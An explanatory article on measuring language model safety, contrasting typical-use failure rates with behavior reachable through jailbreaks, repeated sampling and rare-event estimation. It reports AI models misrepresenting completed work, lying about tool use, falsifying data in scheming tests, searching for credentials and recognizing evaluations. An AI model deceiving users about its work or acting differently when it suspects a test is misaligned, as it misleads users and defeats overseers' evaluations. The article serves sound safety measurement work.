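# Judging an AI model by its typical outputs or by everything it can be induced to say

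## What it means to judge a model by its outputs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents run on such models, and the companies that build the models train them to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. This training works in the great majority of conversations but fails in a few, and it fails more often when someone tries to defeat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that attacks have become more difficult but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs.

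A model can therefore behave well for nearly everyone and still produce harmful text for a determined person. People cite one fact or the other when they call a model aligned (disposed to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values), argue that a company can safely release it, or hold the company responsible for what somebody did with an answer. A fact that settles one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

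### How one prompt yields many answers

Given an input, or prompt, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

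P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each prompt thus has a probability distribution over answers. Some are refusals, some are harmless, and some may be harmful. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behavior when someone samples the model once. For harmful behavior, it is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers. If it is 0.1 and every other answer is a refusal, a user who sends the prompt ten times will on average see nine refusals and one harmful answer, which is as likely to come first as tenth.

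How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. The software picks improbable tokens more often at a high temperature, and at zero it always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding). Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts did not get the same verdict all 20 times. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

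Some of this wavering comes from the grading, because Larsen used other models to grade the answers and they were not perfectly consistent either. The least stable answers were to requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether compliance does any harm, while answers to the 15 prompts about self-harm hardly wavered. The same mechanism applies to the leading commercial systems, but the percentages may not, because the four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than those systems.

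### Safeguards, attackers and safety cases

Refusal training is further training on selected examples that leads a model to decline harmful requests. It makes harmful answers less likely, but usually still possible. The broader term "safeguards" covers refusal training, filters, monitoring, account bans and other measures against misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards as layered, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen its traffic, and later detection and disruption of abuse.

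A developer can separate these layers from the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that handed queries on some topics to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had those safeguards lifted in some areas. "The model" may therefore mean the bare model or the product built around it, and a failure of the bare model may not affect the product's users.

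A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A red team is a group of people or programs that look for failures by acting as attackers, and the developer usually pays for this work. The red team's findings may go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting.

### The choices behind a verdict

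Nobody can examine every answer a model might give to every possible prompt, so any judgment of its behavior is based on inputs that somebody chose and tried a limited number of times. Different inputs, or a different number of tries, can lead to a different judgment.

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs produced it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often twelve models produce excessively long or endlessly repetitive text, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. The paper treats the probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and it warns against reading its figures as rates in real use. Developers' own scores call for the same caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult conversations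 from real use, built around cases that the company's existing models had not yet handled well, and notes that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

It also matters who picks the inputs. Someone with a question about medication writes whatever comes to mind, whereas an attacker picks words for their effect on the model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight systems (models that anyone can download, alter and run), first as written and then in versions that applied known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, which could reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the altered requests, or grading errors. Maple and colleagues conclude that baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks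 are "related but separate system properties". Even the 11.08% figure does not estimate how often the systems fail in ordinary use, because the original requests were all hazardous.

An attacker who can read a model's answers and adjust is a harder test than any fixed list of prompts. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra. Other models had written the prompts on its fixed list to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score worse on it, and they did. Part of the gap between old and new models on such a list comes from which models the prompts were written to defeat. An adversarial search can show that a failure exists and where, but, as Eshra and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how likely that failure is on an independently chosen set of prompts.

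The number of tries has the largest effect on the arithmetic. If a prompt has elicitation probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the chance p that a single try succeeds is 1%, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison between two attacks that were given unequal numbers of tries. A research team had reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival's, but it had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for its own attack and taken only one answer for the rival's. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference does not show which attack is stronger.

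A model can look less safe just because testers repeat the same requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when tested with one greedy answer each, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when it was sampled 10,000 times per request. It looked safer than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 tries per request, and less safe after that.

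An automated judge graded all these answers, and even a tiny error rate matters over 10,000 tries per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by that error alone, count about 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. The judge cannot have been that error-prone on every model, since it found a harmful answer for only 17.9% of requests to another of the five, Olmo-3-7B. Still, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

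Developers have begun to include the number of attempts in their scores. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a milder version and reports what share of the prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten sampled answers.

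Each of these measurements depends on a definition of harm, and some published test sets lack a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a well-known study. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A high failure rate on such a list may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

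### Four standards

Different settings of these choices give four standards for judging a model.

| Standard | Inputs that count | Who chooses them | Number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical behavior | Requests the model ordinarily receives | Ordinary users | One per request, then an average |
| Rare behavior at scale | The same requests | The same users | Every request over a day or a year |
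| Behavior reachable with effort | Any input open to the attacker | Someone who wants the harmful output | As many as a stated budget allows |
| Behavior reachable at all | Any input | Anyone | No limit |

Typical behavior is what a model does on average over the requests it ordinarily receives. The second standard concerns tail risk from the same requests and users. Tail risk is the risk from outputs too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear across millions of requests, and researchers need special statistical methods to estimate it.

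Under the third standard, someone who wants the harm chooses the input. Reachable behavior is behavior that some input can produce, given a stated amount of effort by whoever chooses the input. Stating the effort is essential because "the model can be jailbroken" could describe ten minutes' work by a teenager or a month's work by specialists. A threat model specifies who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose. The natural measure of effort is the time, money and skill needed to obtain the forbidden behavior.

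If there is no limit on the effort spent trying to induce a behavior, the only question is whether the model can produce it at all. One success proves that it can, but failed attempts, however many, cannot rule it out.

Developers often report on more than one standard at a time. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports two findings that can't be inferred from each other: mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

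### One model, three figures

The two standards can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 999,000 are ordinary, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting a harmful answer. The other 1,000 touch on sensitive subjects, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Separately, a red team member spends five hours looking for a prompt that makes the model produce harmful text, and finds one that works 8 times in 10.

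The expected number of harmful outputs in a day of normal traffic is

999,000 × 0.0000001 + 1,000 × 0.001 = 0.0999 + 1 ≈ 1.1

Averaged over all requests, about one answer in 900,000 is harmful, so a test of a few thousand typical requests would almost certainly find no harmful answers. The sensitive requests make up a thousandth of the traffic but account for about nine tenths of the expected harm.

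The chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is

1 − (0.9999999)^999,000 × (0.999)^1,000 ≈ 0.67

or 67%. One day in three passes without any, and other days bring two or more. The expected count and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide when both are small. Angell and colleagues give the simpler case of a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance each. That model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of seeing at least one on any particular day is 63%.

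The invented model fails 80% of the time under attack, and an attacker who sends the same wording twice has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A fair statement of the result would also include the five hours of searching that came first, which the 80% doesn't reflect. The result does show that the model can be induced to produce the behavior.

So the same model produces about 1.1 harmful outputs a day, has a 67% chance of producing at least one each day, and fails 80% of the time under attack. A fix can improve some of these figures without improving the others. If the developer made the model ten times safer on sensitive requests, the daily count would drop to about 0.2 and the chance of at least one harmful output to 18%, but the attacker's wording might work as well as before. If the developer blocked only that wording, the daily figures would not change. The attack success rate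 can also affect the daily count. If the wording leaked and 100 people a day each sent it once, the same model would produce about 80 more harmful outputs a day in normal traffic.

An evaluator has to decide which population of requests a score should describe, and a security engineer has to decide how much effort the best attack must take before the system is good enough. A court has to decide whether the maker should have foreseen the use that led to the harm, and whether the maker did enough to guard against that use.

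## Typical behavior and what an average leaves out

An average describes a model's typical behavior only if the requests behind it resemble ordinary use. To define the average exactly, let D be a distribution of requests, meaning a statement of which requests can arrive and what share of the total each makes up. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of a particular failure, such as inventing a fact, on request x. The average-case failure rate is the sum, over all requests, of

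R = Σ D(x) × p(x)

In practice, an evaluator draws n requests from D, samples one answer to each and reports the share that fail. If the true rate is 0.1% and the evaluator draws 10,000 requests independently, about ten answers will fail, give or take three.

The formula leaves several choices open. D may count users, conversations or turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply), and counting turns gives more weight to people who write a lot. The product's settings also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because the vast majority of use happens there. The company ran capability tests at maximum effort to estimate an upper bound. R counts all failures equally, so a wrong date counts as much as encouragement to self-harm unless the evaluator keeps categories separate.

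### Fixed benchmarks and real traffic

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same list of requests, usually weighted equally. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, and the list can include dangerous requests that ordinary users seldom send. However, a model's failure rate on the list may differ from its failure rate in ordinary use.

Lists of test prompts also become less useful as models improve. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give the example of two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on one set of science questions but differed by more than 20% on a harder set. They recommend testing each model on prompts that it passes about half the time, because these reveal the most about its ability. Such prompts are good for ranking models but are a poor sample of ordinary requests, most of which a current model handles easily. OpenAI's difficult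 conversations, which replaced older tests that had become too easy, have the same limitation.

The alternative is to take D from the product's own traffic. After release, a developer can grade a random sample of real conversations. Before release, the new model has no traffic, so the developer can replay users' conversations with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked user turns at random, cut each conversation off after that turn and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

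For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, real traffic in the second and third weeks after release contained these rates of deceptive or unfounded answers per 100,000 turns:

- 322 with fabricated facts
- 259 that misrepresented what work the model had completed
- 247 that concealed uncertainty
- 207 that lied about the use of tools

Each of these failures therefore occurred in roughly one turn in 300 to 500. The figures cover only part of ChatGPT's use, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

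The same researchers compared rates in traffic with failures on OpenAI's difficult prompts. The table gives both for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Difficult prompts | ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 39 |
| Self-harm | 1,300 | 4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 11 |

Part of the gap may come from safeguards, since OpenAI runs the difficult prompts on the model without them. But the ratio between the columns varies, from about 1,200 for violence to 60 for sexual content, and one category with no failures on the difficult prompts still had some in traffic. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on difficult sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in traffic rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns.

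Replay also got that change wrong, though it did better overall. Among the comparable categories whose rates changed by at least half between one model and the next, it predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. It forecast 198 lies about tools per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207, up from 65 for GPT-5.2. Its worst miss was on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, replay was on average no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It is most useful when behavior changes a lot, which is when developers most need a forecast.

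OpenAI used replay again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor looked for serious misbehavior, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of the runs by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). The share of tasks with less serious flags fell from 19.46% to 13.62%. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the agent different work.

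### Claims that need an average

Most people who use a chatbot ask ordinary questions and never try to defeat its safeguards. How well the model serves them depends on its average performance on requests like theirs, so claims that it is useful or does little everyday harm should rest on that average. At GPT-5.4's rates, a million turns would contain about 3,200 answers with fabricated facts and 37 with disallowed self-harm content. A developer deciding what to fix needs both numbers, which a jailbreak's success rate doesn't provide, and a judgment of how much worse one failure is than the other.

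Ordinary requests also reveal failures that tests of harmful requests miss. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any list of forbidden requests, and only legitimate questions would show that it was useless. Lies about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and users encountered them while asking for ordinary help, without any attack.

It is less clear what a developer should do when a benchmark and live traffic give different results. In one of the tests behind the August update to ChatGPT, a program plays a difficult user through a long conversation about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. It released the update and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

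The live result is better evidence about the typical user, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because self-harm failures are so rare in traffic. If the rate were 4 per 100,000 turns, an experiment with 25,000 turns would contain one failure on average. If the rate tripled, it would contain three, and chance could easily produce or hide that difference. OpenAI describes the methods as complementary, with purpose-built tests better for rare but severe risks and replay better for the range of problems likely to occur in traffic.

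### Whose requests, and in what setting

A rate measured on one population of requests may not hold even for the same population later. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehavior from week to week and found that the rate for the median category varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this. Anyone reporting a rate from real traffic therefore needs to give the date and describe the product, as well as name the model.

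The problem is worse for tests that contain no real requests. Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Many propensity tests work like questionnaires. They briefly describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, often with a choice of prepared answers. One such test casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

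Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that safety questionnaires for AI models lack construct validity, meaning they do not measure what they are supposed to. In psychology, a questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way. For a questionnaire about a model's safety to be valid, the model's answers would have to match its behavior once developers connect it to tools and let it act as an agent, and that behavior would have to hold across the many situations in which people use it.

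Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first condition and give four reasons to doubt it. An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its available actions, its interaction with its surroundings and its internal processing. They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that is due for replacement. In a questionnaire, the model would be told outright that it will be replaced and that it could secretly copy itself, then asked whether it would. An agent would receive a jumble of lunch plans, office chat, a fire safety policy and an email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and then think of copying itself without being prompted. They call their case preliminary and the underlying question an open empirical one. Their argument shows that nobody can assume a model's answers match its actions, but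 not that the two always diverge.

Even a realistic question can test something other than what its author intended. A post in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter discusses a benchmark question from a traveler to Thailand who is choosing between an elephant trek and a visit to an elephant sanctuary. The benchmark's designers left out any mention of animal welfare, but DeepSeek v3's written reasoning described the question as a common dilemma for tourists who want to make an ethical choice. The post argues that people who write about treks and sanctuaries together nearly always recommend the sanctuary, so a model can repeat that familiar opinion without any wider tendency to protect animals. Even if that is right, the question is a fair sample of how the model answers travelers who ask it, though it is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it came across an elephant trek while booking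 a whole holiday.

The best way to answer the criticism that a test has poor validity is to build it from deployment data. Replay starts from real requests, in the product where people made them. Replay is harder with agents, because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They asked a judge model to tell real runs from simulated ones. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

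Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. The resulting failure rates were typically within a factor of about three of those in OpenAI's own traffic. For six kinds of failure linked to agents' work, the errors in these estimates were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds, as one would expect from a collection of short chats.

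Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for artificial tests. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found fault with their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's program for staging invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Both methods may be measuring general quality, as they acknowledge, and matching rankings don't show how often a model fails. Replay also can't replace staged scenarios, because ordinary traffic contains few high-stakes dilemmas, though people dispute what a staged scenario reveals about a model's character.

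### Failures concentrated in a few users

An average can be low because failures are rare for everyone, or because they fall on a small group. Suppose that 1% of users are especially vulnerable, that they send 1% of the requests, and that the model fails on 10% of those and on none of the others. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%

A model that failed on 0.1% of everyone's requests would have the same average. If a group sends a share w of the requests and the overall failure rate is R, we can conclude only that the group's own failure rate is no higher than R/w. With R at 0.1%, the limit is 10% for a group that sends 1% of requests. For a group that sends 0.1%, the limit is 100%, so the model could be failing on every request from that group.

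Repeated use widens the difference. If failures are independent, a person who sends 20 requests has a 2% chance of at least one failure at a 0.1% failure rate, and an 88% chance at a 10% rate. In a test of 1,000 random requests, only about ten would come from the vulnerable group. The evaluator would expect to see one failure and couldn't tell from it that there was a pattern.

These numbers are invented, but the same could be true of some published rates. GPT-5.4 gave answers that broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) in 32 of every 100,000 turns, up from 13 for GPT-5.2. Most turns concern homework, code or recipes and are unlikely to prompt such an answer. If only 1% of turns could prompt one, the failure rate among those turns would be 3.2%.

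The obvious remedy is to report rates for subgroups. OpenAI moved toward this with the August update, when it published its first separate tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers in 98.7% of the self-harm cases and 80.8% of the eating disorder cases, a difference that a combined score would have hidden. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the scores show where the model has trouble with teenagers' requests, but they don't measure how often a teenager using ChatGPT gets a bad answer.

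To find that out, a developer could replay or sample the conversations of teenagers alone. OpenAI already estimates which users are under 18 in order to apply stricter rules to them, so it could at least roughly select their conversations. Other vulnerable groups are harder to identify. A person in a mental health crisis may never say so, and sorting users by psychological state would create a privacy problem. The exclusions from OpenAI's traffic samples could also matter, because people may prefer temporary chats for the subjects they find most sensitive. If a developer cannot identify a group, it can still report failure rates by topic, or the share of users who encounter a given failure at least once in a month. It should report that share beside the rate per turn, because at the same rate per turn, a lower share would mean that the failures were concentrated among fewer people.

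### Models that recognize a test

An average also misleads if the model behaves differently during the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it in two ways, which give very different numbers.

Researchers can ask a model directly whether a conversation is a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 this about its own runs, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests. It also classed 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, many from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. These results measure how recognizable the tests are, but they don't establish that GPT-5.2 thought it was being tested while taking them.

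The other way is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly working against its instructions) and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for newer models are higher. Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in 41.1% of runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of its scenarios, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because the model so often recognized the tests. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, describes still more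 signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model that recognizes a test may not change its behavior. If it does, the results can mislead in either direction, because the model may take more care when it expects a grader, or less when it concludes that nothing real is at stake. In simulated security exercises, Astra attacked outside targets, and its reasoning often raised the possibility of a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute could not say how far this had influenced the attacks. Even when Astra's written reasoning doesn't mention a simulation, Astra may have suspected one, since OpenAI found that its reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than that of earlier models.

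Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of replayed chats as tests, almost the same share as for real chats. The method worked less well for Astra's coding tasks, where 9.6% of replayed runs contained remarks about being tested, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which a judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. It also repeated its comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol using only tasks on which neither model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so remarks about testing do not explain its advantage, though recognizing tests without mentioning them still could.

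Grading live traffic avoids most of this difficulty because the conversations are real, but by the time it finds a bad answer, a user has already received it. A trial on a small share of users before full release, like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.6, exposes fewer people to bad answers. It also yields fewer conversations, so it reveals the least about the rarest failures.

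## Rare harmful outputs in ordinary use

A failure too rare to show up in a trial of 25,000 turns can still occur many times a day once a product is in general use. With enough ordinary requests, this can happen even if no one is trying to cause the failure.

### Small probabilities at large volume

Suppose that n people each send one request, and that each request has a probability e of getting a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is n × e, and the chance of at least one is

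1 − (1 − e)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−n × e)

This is the formula for repeated tries, with n users in place of n attempts by one person. The approximation is very close when e is small, and it depends only on the product n × e. The chance is 63% when the product is 1, as in the earlier example of a million queries a day, and 95% when it is 3.

The most popular products handle far more than a million requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. The table shows how often failures of different rarity would occur at that volume.

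| Chance per message | Expected number per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.025 | 2.5% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 60% |

The number of users matters as well as the number of messages. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has more than 1 billion active users. A failure that one user in a million encounters each month would therefore affect about 1,000 people.

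The formula assumes that failures are independent. If a faulty update caused 1,000 failures in one day and there were none for the rest of the year, the expected number for the year would be the same as at a steady rate of about three a day, but most days would have no failures. The expected count is therefore more robust than the chance of at least one failure when failures are not independent.

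### What a clean test rules out

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But if the true rate were r, the chance of a clean result in n independent tests would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which can be substantial even when r is well above zero. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

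The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests. It could also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any such result how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the trial followed and for how long. The same questions apply to language models, where an automated grader detects the harmful outputs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to judging evidence on drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 test requests came from teenagers and the test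 found no failures, the failure rate for teenagers could still be about 6%.

The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate how many tests are needed. To be 95% confident that a failure is rarer than one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests with no failures. For one in a billion, it needs about 3 billion, which is more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic. Measuring a rate accurately takes even more tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes some 10 million samples.

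Replaying real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT, but the prediction covered only kinds that occur in at least 0.003% of traffic. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 75,000 messages. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

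A clean sample also cannot prove that a model ever fails. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using the exact probability a model assigns to every answer. They search for harmful answers to a given prompt by whatever method works best, then add up the probabilities the original model gives them. The true probability of harm can't be lower than that sum, since the search can only have missed harmful answers. This lower bound is certain as long as the judge of harm is right, but it doesn't show how much harm the search missed.

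### The same request 10,000 times

The brute-force way to look for rare failures is to send each request many times, as Angell and colleagues did with their 313 harmful requests. For each of the five models, the table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
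| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling separates the last four models, but they are almost impossible to tell apart with one answer per request, because the difference between them is then only one to five failures out of 313.

The 10,000 answers could go to 10,000 people who each ask once, as would happen with a popular product, or to one very persistent user. However, few people ask a chatbot how to forge a passport, so the percentages aren't failure rates in ordinary use. They also obscure large differences between requests. A request that gets a harmful answer nine times in ten counts as one failure, but a request that gets one only once in 10,000 times also has a 63% chance of counting as a failure. To estimate how many harmful answers to expect, an evaluator needs the elicitation probability of each request.

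### Importance sampling

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling wastes nearly all the work on refusals. Importance sampling, a much older statistical method, draws answers from a different source in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues use it in four steps:

1. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that refuses less often.
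2. They sample k answers to the request from the unsafe version.
3. An automated judge marks each answer as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
4. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version, and take the average.

If P is the original model's probability of an answer y and Q is the unsafe version's, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

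Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Suppose also that the alteration made every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate will be 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's actual rate. An evaluator who took 500 answers from the original model instead would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

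The method works badly when the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original model gives. Most runs then miss that kind of answer, and their estimates are too low. Occasionally a run includes one, and its enormous weight makes the estimate far too high. Altering the model more heavily produces more harmful answers but also makes this mismatch worse. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe version with the original and use a tenth of the requests to find the settings that give the steadiest estimates.

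Their estimates matched those from brute force but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The saving also held for two failures that ordinary users do meet, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Angell and colleagues tested these with innocent but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist, because typical harmless questions go wrong too rarely for brute force to check the estimates.

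The same difficulty affects their lowest estimates for harmful requests. If a request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about 90% of brute-force runs of 10,000 samples would contain none, so there is little to compare the estimate with. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by choosing events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. Their method retrains the model to make the event more common. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of brute-force sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million.

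That is good evidence that importance sampling can reach such rare events, though with wide margins of error. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of repeated runs with 128 samples per estimate had errors within a factor that averaged 16. The events concerned which tokens appear in a text, which is much easier to check than harm. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores rare outputs by making small changes to existing ones. It found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

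Liu and colleagues have the original model write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals, so they don't need to build an unsafe version. At each pause, their method copies partial answers that seem to be heading toward harm, drops some of the others, and reweights the answers so that the total probability stays the same. Poor choices about which answers to copy or drop make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

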